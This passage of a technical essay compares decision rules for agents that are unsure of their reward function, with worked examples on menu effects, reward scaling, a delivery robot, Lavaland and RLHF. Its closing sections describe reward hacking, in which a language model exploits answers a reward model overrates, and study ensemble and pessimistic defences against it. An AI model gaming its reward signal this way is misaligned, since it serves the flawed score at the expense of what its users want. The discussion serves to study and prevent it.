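Removing an option can have the same effect. With all six policies available, the deterministic choice is policy 5. Without policy 2, the best value at w = 0.28 falls from 2.88 to 2.35, so policy 3's maximum regret falls to 0.10, while policy 5's is 0.45. The agent therefore switches from policy 5 to policy 3, even though it wasn't going to choose policy 2. This violates condition alpha from the previous section, which maximality, E-admissibility and the worst-case value rule all satisfy. The worst-case value rule chooses policy 5 with or without policy 2.

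*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) shows that any option that is best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable new option. For example, adding a policy worth −10 at w = 0.28 and 10 at w = 0.7 makes policy 1 the minimax-regret choice. Each of the six original policies then has its maximum regret at w = 0.7, where policy 1's value is closest to 10. Policy 1 has a maximum regret of 7.20, compared with 7.22 for policy 6, 7.30 for policy 3 and 12.88 for the added policy. Someone who controls which options are available therefore has considerable control over what a deterministic minimax-regret agent chooses.

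However, a new option affects regret only by raising V*(r), so adding one that isn't strictly best under any reward changes nothing. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that minimax regret therefore can't produce the decoy effect, in which shoppers are drawn to a product because the shop has put a clearly inferior version next to it.

### Which axiom to give up

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that removing "an undesirable strategy" could change which of the remaining strategies minimax regret chooses. Manski recounts that Chernoff thought this very serious but gave no further argument. The word "undesirable" is also misleading, because an option can affect the choice only if it is best under at least one possible reward function.

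The worst-case value rule avoids the problem, but its choice can change after a step that all the policies share. In the earlier case, a step worth 0 under r₁ and 1 under r₂ comes before all six policies. With the step included, policy 5 guarantees 2.65 and policy 3 guarantees 3.00, so the rule initially chooses the plan that ends with policy 3. Once the agent has taken the step and counts only future reward, the rule chooses policy 5. Minimax regret makes the same choice both times, because a bonus that every policy receives cancels out of the regret.

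Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied such rules by the axioms they satisfy. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) explains two of the relevant axioms. The worst-case value rule violates bonus invariance, which requires that adding the same amount to every option in one scenario never changes the choice. Minimax regret violates row adjunction, which requires that a new option never changes the choice among the old ones. According to Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Kenneth Arrow took Milnor's work to show in effect that every proposed rule breaks at least one reasonable axiom. Nehring thinks this contributed to a loss of interest in the subject.

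An example of Nehring's shows that randomising doesn't remove the conflict. There are three base rewards, any weighting of them is possible, and the agent may use any mixture. Let f be worth 0 under all three and g be worth 3, −2 and −2.

- The first menu adds (−2, 3, −2) and (−2, −2, 3), so that g has a counterpart for each reward. Nothing in the evidence favours one of the three over the others, and mixing them equally yields −1/3 under every reward. The agent should choose f.
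- The second menu contains (−3, 2, 2), (0, 0, 0) and (2, −3, −3). Here the second and third rewards always agree, so the agent can treat them as one. The two outer options then mirror each other, and mixing them equally yields −1/2. The agent should choose (0, 0, 0).
- The third menu adds 3, −2 and −2 to everything in the second. Its options are f, g and (5, −5, −5), and the middle one is now g. If a common bonus makes no difference, the agent should choose g.

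The agent therefore chooses f over g from the first menu and g over f from the third. Minimax regret produces all three choices. Maximising worst-case value selects f from both the first and third menus, which is consistent but does not account for the bonus argument.

Later axiom systems for minimax regret accept this trade. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) includes two conditions that *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) restates. The first is the form of independence that Seidenfeld and colleagues also use, which concerns mixing every option with the same further option. The second is a weaker form of menu independence, which applies only when the added options are never strictly best. Stoye also treats failures of full menu independence as evidence that a person perceives ambiguity, which is uncertainty that no single probability distribution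 captures. With a single prior, the menu has no effect because the agent plans for the mean reward.

The worst-case value rule has its own axiomatic foundation. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that Milnor's axioms still single it out when different scenarios have different possible payoffs, as long as those payoffs overlap. If the payoffs in some scenarios are always below those in all the others, the axioms allow the agent to ignore the bad scenarios. Ignoring them would remove the difficulty with a reward under which every policy is worth 0.5.

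### Should the menu matter?

Nehring argues that menu dependence is right for an agent that has already made every comparison its evidence supports. If choosing an option means judging it best in itself, consistency across menus is compelling, because an apple that is better than a pear is still better when a mango is also available. But when no option is better than the others under every candidate reward function, the agent can't make that judgement. It can only ask which choice has the most even support from all the candidates, and that depends on what else it could have chosen.

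Nehring's example is Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. A secular life is worth −10 if some god exists and 0 otherwise. Following a faith is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if another god does and −1 if no god exists. Each possibility works like a candidate reward function, and there is no more evidence for one god than for another.

If there is only one faith to choose, secular life has a maximum regret of 19 and faith a maximum of 1, so minimax regret recommends faith. If there are many faiths, each has a maximum regret of 20, while secular life still has 19. Choosing at random among m faiths is worth −11 + 20/m if some god exists, which is less than the −10 from secular life when m is greater than 20. Minimax regret then recommends a secular life.

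Nehring thinks this kind of difference makes sense. Following a faith is worthwhile only if its god has a probability of at least 5 per cent. Someone who chooses one of many faiths acts as if its god met this threshold, although the same reasoning supports every other faith, and more than 20 gods can't all meet it. If only one faith is available, choosing it doesn't mean favouring it over equally good alternatives.

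This is a defence of menu dependence in general, and Nehring prefers a different rule to minimax regret. That rule scores each option under each extreme candidate, from 0 for the worst admissible option to 1 for the best, and then maximises the lowest score. When the choice is between secular life and a single faith, it recommends a fair coin toss. Minimax regret recommends faith with probability 0.95 when the agent can randomise, because regret depends on the size of the stakes, and therefore on the units of each reward.

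Manski gives Chernoff a more practical reply. He argues that an axiom matters only if violating it makes someone worse off, and that a unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated. This is true but not very reassuring. Maximality permits four of the six policies, and if others can steer an agent among those four by adding options, the agent may lose a lot without ever choosing a dominated policy.

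How much this objection matters depends on where the menu comes from. If the menu contains every possible policy in a known decision process, nobody can add to it without changing the process. If it is a shortlist that someone has drawn up, the objection is serious. The agent can then choose a reference menu in advance and measure regret against the best policy on it, even when that policy is no longer available. Removing an option the agent didn't choose would then never change its choice, so it would stay with policy 5 after losing policy 2. But the agent would have to justify the reference menu, and by staying with policy 5 it would accept a maximum regret of 0.45 relative to the policies still available, when policy 3 would give 0.10.

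## How the rules depend on the scale and zero point of each reward

Minimax regret chose policy 5 by comparing losses under one reward with losses under another. The comparison makes sense only if both rewards use the same units. In the coin example they do, because a bet pays in the same currency on heads and on tails. But evidence about reward functions usually doesn't determine a candidate reward's units or zero point. If changing these changes a rule's choice, the choice depends on how someone wrote down the reward set rather than on what they know.

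### What the evidence leaves open

Besides rescaling a reward function or adding a constant to it, which Grand-Clément also notes are harmless, there is a less obvious change that leaves the optimal policies as they were. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run this adds

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

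because every later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent doesn't control where it starts, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced this change, which is known as potential shaping. They proved that, apart from positive scaling, no other change is sure to preserve the optimal policies unless we know more about the process.

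Adding a constant c to every reward is potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. This is harmless only if the process never ends. If the agent can end the process, adding 1 to the reward at each step favours policies that keep it going.

Two reward functions that depend only on the state and the action rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by a positive scale factor and potential shaping. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof of this by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate.

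Richer data don't help much. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider someone who states a preference between any two lotteries over whole courses of events. Even these preferences fix the reward only up to a positive multiple and shaping. Noisy comparisons seem to reveal more. In the usual model, a person picks x over y with probability

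1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(x) − G(y)))),

where G is the total discounted reward and β measures how consistent the person is. If β is known, the error rates reveal the size of each gap, so inconsistent answers are more informative than perfectly consistent ones. But the probability depends only on β times the gap. Someone with rewards twice as large and half the consistency would give the same answers equally often. The units therefore come from an assumption about how people make mistakes.

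### Which rules are affected

Suppose we rescale and shift each corner rᵢ of the reward set separately, so that every policy's value there becomes

aᵢ·V(π, rᵢ) + bᵢ, with aᵢ > 0.

The constant bᵢ is the same for all policies, and potential shaping affects only bᵢ.

Maximality is unaffected. One policy's lead over another at a corner is multiplied by aᵢ, which can't change its sign.

E-admissibility is unaffected too, provided the set includes its weighted averages. If π is best for the average that gives each old corner weight λᵢ, it is also best for the average that gives each new corner a weight proportional to λᵢ/aᵢ. The factors aᵢ cancel, so the new average is a positive multiple of the old one plus a constant.

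For minimax regret, the constant bᵢ cancels because it adds the same amount to every policy's value at corner i. The factor aᵢ still changes how much a loss at that corner counts. The worst-case value rule and interval dominance compare values at different corners, so both aᵢ and bᵢ can affect them.

| Rule | Shifting one reward | Rescaling one reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | no effect | no effect |
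| E-admissibility | no effect | no effect |
| Minimax regret | no effect | can change the choice |
| Interval dominance | can change the choice | can change the choice |
| Worst-case value | can change the choice | can change the choice |

In the six-policy example, the corners are the rewards at w = 0.28 and w = 0.7. The next table shows what happens if we either multiply the reward at w = 0.7 by 10 or add 3 to every policy's value under that reward.

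| Policy | Maximum regret | Maximum regret, 0.7 corner × 10 | Lowest value | Lowest value, 0.7 corner + 3 | Highest value, 0.7 corner + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 5.80 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 16.00 | 1.20 | 2.88 | 4.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 2.28 | 2.28 | 5.70 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 15.50 | 1.25 | 2.30 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 4.50 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 5.35 |
| 6 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 5.78 |

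Multiplying one reward by 10 changes the minimax regret choice from policy 5 to policy 3. Adding 3 to one reward changes the worst-case value choice from policy 5 to policy 2. It also raises the best guaranteed value to 2.88, which is below every policy's highest value, so interval dominance now permits all six policies. These include policy 4, even though policy 5 still has a higher value at both corners.

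Minimax regret without randomising selects policy 2 if the factor is below about 0.33, policy 5 between 0.33 and 1.33, policy 3 between 1.33 and 17.6, and policy 1 above 17.6. The worst-case value rule selects policy 1 if the added constant is below −1.58, policy 3 between −1.58 and −0.07, policy 5 between −0.07 and 1.15, and policy 2 above 1.15. Depending on the factor or constant, each rule can therefore select any of the four policies that maximality permits.

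In general, the worst-case value rule can choose any policy that maximality permits if the zero points are set suitably, and minimax regret can do the same, ties aside, if the scales are. Suppose each corner is shifted so that the policy is worth 0 there. Its worst-case value is then 0, and a policy with a higher worst-case value would be better at every corner and so dominate it. For minimax regret, suppose each corner is rescaled so that the policy's regret there is 1. A policy with a smaller maximum regret would again dominate it. (If the policy has no regret at some corner, a large enough factor there rules out its rivals, unless one of them ties with it.) Neither rule ever chooses a dominated policy, so, ties aside, maximality permits exactly the policies that minimax regret could choose under some choice of units. An agent that considers the units meaningless and wants a choice that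 holds up under all of them therefore ends up using maximality again.

Averaging over a prior is also sensitive to scale. With equal weight on the two corners, the agent follows policy 3, but it switches to policy 2 if we divide the reward at 0.7 by 10. Scale also matters when we compare E-admissible policies by the share of the reward set for which each is best. Multiplying the reward at 0.7 by 10 lowers policy 2's share from 29 to 4 per cent and policy 3's from 63 to 50 per cent, and raises policy 1's from 8 to 46 per cent.

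### Unbounded sets and the box

If a demonstrator's behaviour is optimal under a reward function r, it is also optimal under any positive multiple of r, so the feasible set is unbounded. A policy with any regret under r has ten times as much under 10r, so its maximum regret over the set is infinite. In the environment where the demonstrations took place, the agent can avoid this by copying the demonstrator, who has no regret under any feasible reward. In other environments, there may be no policy that has zero regret under every feasible reward.

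In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, the demonstrator always picks action a₁ in the start state. In the environment where the agent must act, a₁ keeps it in the start state, while another action, a₂, leads out. One feasible reward is zero in the start state and k everywhere else, so always picking a₁ has regret γk/(1 − γ). Another gives k for a₁, so always picking a₂ has regret k/(1 − γ). The demonstrations put no limit on k. For every policy, including randomised ones, some sequence of feasible rewards makes the regret grow without bound. Every policy therefore has infinite maximum regret, and minimax regret can't be used to choose between them.

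If we assume a noisy demonstrator with a known β, the scale is fixed, but the feasible set is still unbounded because the potentials can take any value. When the reward is a function of state and action alone, the shaping term built from them contains the original environment's transition probabilities, so it no longer cancels if those probabilities change. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that may also depend on the next state. In that case, data that show only how good each action is in the original environment do not restrict the expected reward of any state-action pair whose transitions have changed.

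The usual fix for worst-case methods is to keep only rewards between −1 and 1. To see what this assumes, suppose an agent can either stay in the start state forever or leave for a new state and remain there, with discount factor γ = 0.9. The agent receives reward x for each step it stays, z for the step on which it leaves, and y for each step in the new state. The demonstrations imply only that z is at most x. The total discounted reward is 10x for staying and z + 9y for leaving.

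With all three rewards between −1 and 1, staying has a maximum regret of 18 (when x = z = −1 and y = 1) and leaving has a maximum regret of 20 (when x = 1 and z = y = −1), so the agent stays. If we raise the upper limit for the new state alone from 1 to 2, the maximum regret of staying rises to 27 and the agent leaves. No demonstration involved the new state, so the agent's choice depends on the limit we set for that state's reward.

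The shape of the box matters here, but its overall size doesn't, because limits of −10 and 10 would just multiply every regret by 10. Using a cube assumes that the reward could be equally extreme in every state. That may be reasonable if someone has thought about it, but a modeller who chose −1 and 1 for convenience probably hasn't. Maximality and E-admissibility don't need a box, since they depend only on which policy is better under each reward. But they permit both staying and leaving, so they don't help an agent that must choose between them.

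### Choosing a common zero

One repair is to pick a single representative, a canonical form, for each family of rewards that differ only by shaping. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues do this with a reference policy. If V₀(s) is the value of following the reference policy from state s under r, they replace r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − V₀(s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a)·V₀(s′).

This is potential shaping with V₀ as the potential. It gives the reference policy a value of 0 under every reward, so a policy's value becomes its improvement over the reference policy. The worst-case value rule then maximises the guaranteed improvement.

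The choice now depends on the reference policy. If the reference picks uniformly at random among the six policies, the rule chooses policy 3, which beats the random choice by at least 0.30. If the reference is one of the four policies that maximality permits, the rule can return that policy, for the reason given above. This seems sensible for an agent that is replacing a policy already in use, because people may care most about not ending up worse off. If no policy is already in use, the zero point is as arbitrary as before.

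Researchers developed canonical forms mainly to measure how far a learned reward is from the true one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC. It subtracts averages of each reward to remove shaping, then measures the correlation between the results, which does not depend on their scale. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues instead divide each canonical reward by a norm, a measure of its overall size, before taking the distance between them. They prove that their distances give both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, expressed as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. All distances with this property agree up to constant factors.

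Constant factors can change which policy is chosen, even though they don't matter for showing that two rewards are close. In the six-policy example, a factor of 1.34 is enough to change the minimax-regret choice from policy 5 to policy 3. The norm also mattered in Skalse, Motwani and colleagues' experiments, which compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random processes with 32 states and four actions. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, but it fell to 0.052 when they used different norms for scaling and for measuring distance. Their own method was less sensitive to the norm, with correlations of 0.856 under one and 0.873 under another. They measured regret relative to the range of values, so these results can't show whether dividing by the range is the right way to compare losses.

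Canonical forms can also be hard to compute. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike those in its training data, where its values may be wrong. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a 10-by-10 grid, which has at least 10,000 transitions if the agent can jump between any two cells but fewer than 400 if it moves one cell at a time. Using a reference policy avoids some of these problems but requires computing that policy's value under every reward.

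### Choosing a common scale

Philosophers face the same problem when someone is unsure which moral theory is right. Halving average wellbeing to quadruple the population is wrong under average utilitarianism, but not doing so is wrong under total utilitarianism. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord ask which wrong would be more serious in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, and neither theory determines the answer. They study ways of putting theories on a common scale by equalizing a statistic, such as the range or the variance, across them.

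Ted Lockhart proposed equalising ranges, so that the best option counts as equally good under every theory and the worst as equally bad. For the six policies, this means dividing regret at w = 0.28 by 1.95 and regret at w = 0.7 by 1.60. Minimax regret still chooses policy 5, with a maximum of 0.28 compared with 0.31 for policy 3. Adding a policy worth 0 at w = 0.28 and 1.25 at w = 0.7 increases the range at w = 0.28 to 2.88 and changes the choice to policy 3, even though policy 5 is much better than the new policy at both values of w. Under ordinary minimax regret, adding an option that isn't best under any reward leaves the regrets of the other options unchanged. When ranges are equalised, it can change them, so anyone who can add a bad enough option can influence the choice.

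Rescaling rewards to equal ranges also gives a reward that barely distinguishes between the policies as much influence as any other. Suppose we add a reward to the set under which policy 5 is worth 0.499 and the other five are worth 0.5. Its range is 0.001, so policy 5 has the largest possible regret after rescaling, and the agent chooses policy 3. If policy 5 were also worth 0.5, the new reward would have no influence, because Lockhart makes an exception for theories that rank all options equally.

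**Equal variances.** Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli both objected that there is no particular reason to equalise the best and worst options rather than others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour equalising variance. They formalise in two ways the idea that every theory should have equal influence, and variance is the only statistic they can derive from reasonable assumptions in both.

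But variance depends on how we count options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online post about the same research, points out that adding a copy of an option changes the variance but not the range. Adding 22 copies of policy 6 to the example would change the minimax regret choice from policy 5 to policy 3. Copies are common in decision processes, because two policies that differ only in states they never reach behave identically. In a 10-by-10 grid with four moves per cell, a route through ten cells corresponds to 4⁹⁰ deterministic policies, and a route through 20 cells to 4⁸⁰. Counting every deterministic policy equally therefore gives the shorter route about a million times the weight of the longer one.

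**Which options to include.** If an agent rescales the rewards separately for each decision, its choices can form a cycle. Suppose three rewards rank three options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. When only two options are available, each of these methods makes the gap between them the same size under every reward. Averaging then amounts to a majority vote, which favours A over B, B over C and C over A. Minimax regret with equal ranges can't choose between two available options if neither dominates the other, because each has a maximum regret of exactly 1.

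Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid the circularity by using all the decisions a person might face, weighted by the prior probability of facing each. But people often adopt minimax regret because they don't want to rely on a prior. An agent in a known decision process could instead use all the policies available in that process, although the scale would change whenever the process changed.

Giving each reward equal influence is a principle of fairness, which makes sense if the set represents several people, or values that a person wants to treat alike. It is harder to justify when one reward is true and the agent doesn't know which. The user may care a great deal about the outcome if one candidate is right and hardly at all if another is, and rescaling removes that difference.

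### When rewards share a unit

Candidate rewards can share a common scale even if moral theories can never, or almost never, be compared, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues report some philosophers think. For example, suppose a company knows that it wants to minimise cost but not what repairs will cost. Every candidate reward is then in pounds, and multiplying one of them by 10 would change the price of repairs it implies. Minimax regret compares pounds with pounds, so the objection in this section doesn't apply. The same is true when every candidate counts lives saved.

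The questions put to a user can also set a common scale. Regan and Boutilier note that "is this reward at least b?" can be asked as a standard gamble, a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery. If every lottery uses the same two reference outcomes, the gap between those outcomes is the same under all the candidate rewards. The user's answers then have a definite meaning, but treating this gap as equally important under every candidate is still a convention, and another pair of reference outcomes could give different relative scales.

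A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests giving a dollar the same value under every theory. If money has very little value under one theory, this scaling magnifies the value of everything else under that theory. The commenter proposes using a broad basket of resources instead, which makes this problem less likely.

If the agent is uncertain how to exchange one unit for another, the policy that minimises maximum regret can depend on which unit is used, even when all the rewards are expressed in the same one. Suppose a programme costs £5 million and saves one life, and the agent knows only that a life is worth either £1 million or £10 million. In pounds, funding the programme has a maximum regret of £4 million and declining it has a maximum regret of £5 million, so the agent should fund it. In lives, funding has a maximum regret of four lives (£4 million at £1 million per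 life) and declining has a maximum regret of half a life (£5 million at £10 million per life), so the agent should decline.

Pounds and lives are both legitimate units, and both calculations are correct. Assigning equal probability to the two possible values of a life, £1 million and £10 million, doesn't settle whether to spend £5 million to save one life either. Measured in pounds, the life is worth £5.5 million on average, which favours funding. Measured in lives, the £5 million is worth 2.75 lives on average, which favours declining. Maximality and E-admissibility permit both options in either unit.

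## Which rules make an agent cautious

Once the candidate rewards share a unit, an agent can compare its possible losses, but it must still decide how much risk to take. Researchers often call choice rules more or less conservative, but they don't always mean the same thing by "conservative". Lutz and colleagues describe minimax regret as less conservative than maximising worst-case value, while Lazzati and Metelli worry that minimax regret may be too conservative.

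A conservative agent might guard against the reward function in the set under which its policy would do worst. It might also keep to a default, such as a policy already in use, or avoid steps that it can't undo. An agent can follow any one of these rules without the others.

### A detour and a shortcut

Suppose a delivery robot can take a detour worth 8, take a shortcut over unfamiliar ground worth 10 + x, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The evidence shows only that x lies between −10 and 1. The shortcut is therefore worth between 0 and 11, and is better than the detour when x is above −2.

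The worst-case value rule selects the detour, which guarantees 8. Maximality and E-admissibility permit both routes but reject switching off, which is worse than the detour under every reward. They would still permit the shortcut if x could be as low as −1,000, as long as the set also contained some reward that favours the shortcut. These two rules therefore allow an agent to be cautious but don't require it.

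Under minimax regret, the detour's largest regret is 3 (at x = 1) and the shortcut's is 8 (at x = −10), so an agent that can't randomise takes the detour. If it can randomise and takes the shortcut with probability q, its expected regret is 8q at x = −10 and 3(1 − q) at x = 1. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at q = 3/11, where both are about 2.18. The robot then crosses the unfamiliar ground on more than a quarter of its trips. The 2.18 is an average over the random choice, so if x is −10, a robot that draws the shortcut still has a regret of 8.

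If the upper limit on x rises from 1 to 20, the detour's maximum regret rises to 22, while the shortcut's stays at 8. An agent minimising maximum regret then takes the shortcut if it can't randomise, and takes it with probability 11/15 if it can, even though the unfamiliar ground is as dangerous as before. Minimax regret counts missed gains as much as harm, so one very optimistic reward function in the set can make an agent reckless. In this example, any upper limit above 6 leads an agent that can't randomise to take the shortcut. The worst-case value rule selects the detour whatever the upper limit is.

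A very low possible reward can offset the effect of a very high one. If x could be anywhere from −1,000 to 20, the shortcut's maximum regret would be 998. An agent that can't randomise would return to the detour, and one that can would take the shortcut about 2 per cent of the time.

### Defaults and irreversible steps

An agent that follows the worst-case value rule guards against the worst reward by definition. If the agent measures every policy by its improvement over a default, it also keeps to that default unless another policy dominates the default.

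Measuring each option by its improvement over a default can lead the robot onto the unfamiliar ground. If the shortcut is the default, the detour's improvement over it is −2 − x, which is as low as −3 when x = 1. Switching off could be as much as 11 worse than the shortcut. The worst-case value rule therefore takes the shortcut, because its improvement over itself is always 0. Minimax regret makes the same choice with or without the default.

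None of the rules avoids a step just because it is irreversible, since they compare policies only by their value. Suppose the detour crosses an old bridge that collapses behind the robot. If no reward in the set gives the bridge any value, the worst-case value rule still selects the detour. If losing the bridge might reduce the detour's value by up to 9, the detour guarantees only −1, and the rule ranks it below the shortcut and switching off, which each guarantee 0. The robot spares the bridge only because someone included rewards under which the bridge matters. An agent that expects to learn more about the reward has another reason to keep its options open, but that reason is missing when the policies being compared can't respond to new evidence.

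A designer can deliberately build this kind of caution into the set. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that maximising performance within fixed limits on certain quantities is equivalent to a worst-case problem in which each reward in the set subtracts a different multiple of the amount by which a policy exceeds the limits. If the set includes large enough multiples and some policy stays strictly within every limit, the worst-case choice is the best policy that respects the limits. One of the limited quantities could be the expected number of irreversible steps. Liu, Wu and colleagues tried their algorithm on a small language model, Pythia-70m, which they trained to be helpful within a safety limit. The experiment examined whether training converged, so it is weak evidence about how cautious the model was.

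### How the set decides the choice

The worst-case value rule fails in the opposite way from minimax regret, since a wide set of reward functions can stop the agent from doing anything useful. Suppose the evidence allows a reward function under which any journey is worth −100, perhaps because the robot might disturb a protected habitat. Both routes then have a worst-case value of −100, so they tie and the robot switches off. If switching off might also be worth −100, because someone may be waiting for medicine, all three options tie.

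Under minimax regret, the agent switches off when the set includes the habitat reward, because switching off has a maximum regret of 11, while each route has one of 100. The table compares this set with several others.

| Reward set | Worst-case value | Minimax regret, no randomising | Minimax regret, randomising | Maximality and E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x from −10 to 1 | detour | detour | shortcut 3/11, detour 8/11 | both routes |
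| x from −10 to 20 | detour | shortcut | shortcut 11/15, detour 4/15 | both routes |
| x from −1 to 1 | shortcut | shortcut | shortcut | shortcut |
| x from −10 to −3 | detour | detour | detour | detour |
| x from −10 to 1, or any journey worth −100 | off | off | off 100/111, shortcut 11/111 | all three |

If the robot does not randomise, worst-case value and minimax regret disagree in only one row, but each rule selects each of the three options in at least one row. In these cases, the choice of set matters more than the choice of rule. Narrowing the range of x makes every rule select the same option, and adding one reward function to the set makes the robot switch off.

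The guarantees also depend on the set containing the true reward. If the detour is actually worth −500, a guarantee of 8 over the set is no protection. An experimenter who wants a cautious agent therefore needs a set wide enough to include the real danger and narrow enough to leave some action worth taking.

### Lava that the designer forgot

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) reports an early experiment of this kind, using a set of rewards. It treats the reward function a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants, but only for the environment the designer had in mind. A candidate reward is likely to be the true one if the written reward produces behaviour that scores well under the candidate in the training environment.

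The test used a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the designer wanted the robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The test map was 5 per cent lava, which the designer had forgotten about. Because the training map had no lava, a reward that heavily penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it, so the evidence was consistent with both.

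The agent drew a sample of candidate rewards from the resulting probability distribution and chose the route with the best worst-case value across the sample. A reward's probability affected whether it entered the sample, but not how the agent then chose a route. An agent that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava, while the worst-case agent reliably avoided it in the simpler versions. In a harder version, the agent had no lava detector and received 50 numbers describing each cell. The worst-case agent still did better than the literal one, but it had more trouble when the written reward relied on a terrain classifier that could label lava only as dirt, grass or target.

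Two details of the planning affected the results. The first was the zero point, meaning what every candidate reward values at 0. If it is the starting position, an agent that is very unsure tends to stay where it is. If it is the average behaviour from training, the agent tries to repeat that behaviour. Using the average behaviour worked best, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. A different zero point might work better on other maps.

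The other detail was whether the agent had to use a single worst reward for the whole route or could use a different one at each step. The stepwise version is more pessimistic than the worst-case value rule requires, but it was much more reliable, probably because the extra pessimism made up for rewards missing from the limited sample. If one reward must cover the whole route, the sample needs a member that is suitably harsh about every kind of terrain at once. With a separate minimum at each step, it's enough that some member penalises lava.

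Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. The robot with the shortcut has the same limitation, since under the worst-case value rule it would not take the shortcut no matter how high the upper limit on x was.

### Several reward models at once

Language models are a larger test case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If this training goes on too long, the scores can keep rising while the answers get worse, because the language model finds answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation.

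One remedy is to train several reward models and treat them as a set of candidate rewards. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining their scores for each answer: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The mean gives little protection against overrated answers, since a single model that badly overrates an answer can raise the mean score. The lowest score gives protection as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer.

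Taking the lowest score for each answer is stricter than the worst-case value rule, which averages each reward model's scores over all the answers before taking the lowest. Suppose there are two equally common prompts. One reward model gives a policy's answers 10 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and 10. The policy averages 5 under either model, but its lowest score on each prompt is 0, so under the per-answer rule it would rank below a policy that always scores 1. The per-answer rule is the right test if the true reward might agree with one model on some prompts and with the other elsewhere, but that makes the set of possible rewards much larger than the two models.

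Zero points matter here too, because each reward model may add an arbitrary constant to its scores for each prompt. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt reveal only differences in score, so they don't fix this constant. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also uses the lowest score from an ensemble, but first subtracts each member's average score on recorded answers to the prompt so that all members share a common zero.

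Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three ways of combining scores come from one formula:

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the expectation runs over the reward models and β controls the degree of pessimism. When β is very large, r̃ is the mean score. As β approaches 0, it approaches the lowest score. In between, an adversary may shift probability towards the harsher models but pays more the further it shifts. When the scores follow a bell curve, r̃ is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

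For example, suppose eight reward models score an answer at 1 and two score it at −1. The mean is 0.6 and the minimum is −1. The formula gives about 0.18 when β = 1 and −0.84 when β = 0.1. The bell-curve version, which penalises variance, gives 0.28 and −2.6 for the same values of β, so a variance penalty can produce a value below the worst of the ten scores. The variance is also hard to estimate. With five models, the estimate's typical error is about 71 per cent.

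The formula requires a probability for each reward model, so it is a compromise between a prior and a set. Taking the minimum requires no probabilities, but it uses only the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its models make similar mistakes.

Shared mistakes are the more serious problem, because no way of combining the scores can correct them. If all the reward models have learned to score long answers higher, taking the lowest score still favours length. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that even ensembles whose members had different initial training share some failures. Members that score ordinary answers differently may still give the same wrong scores to the unusual answers that optimisation finds, and the set then leaves out the true reward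 for those answers.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested a pessimistic method that uses only one reward model. A small open language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, generated up to 512 answers to each question, and the method selected one based on its reward score minus a penalty, which was larger for less typical answers. The penalty was a second network's error in predicting the reward model's internal features for that answer, after the network had been trained on typical answers. In effect, the set of rewards contains a range of scores for each answer, wider for less typical answers, and the method uses the bottom of the range.

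On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reward model alone reached a peak accuracy of 79.3 per cent, but this fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 answers to choose from. The table shows the percentage accuracy with 512 answers on all three tests.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
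| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

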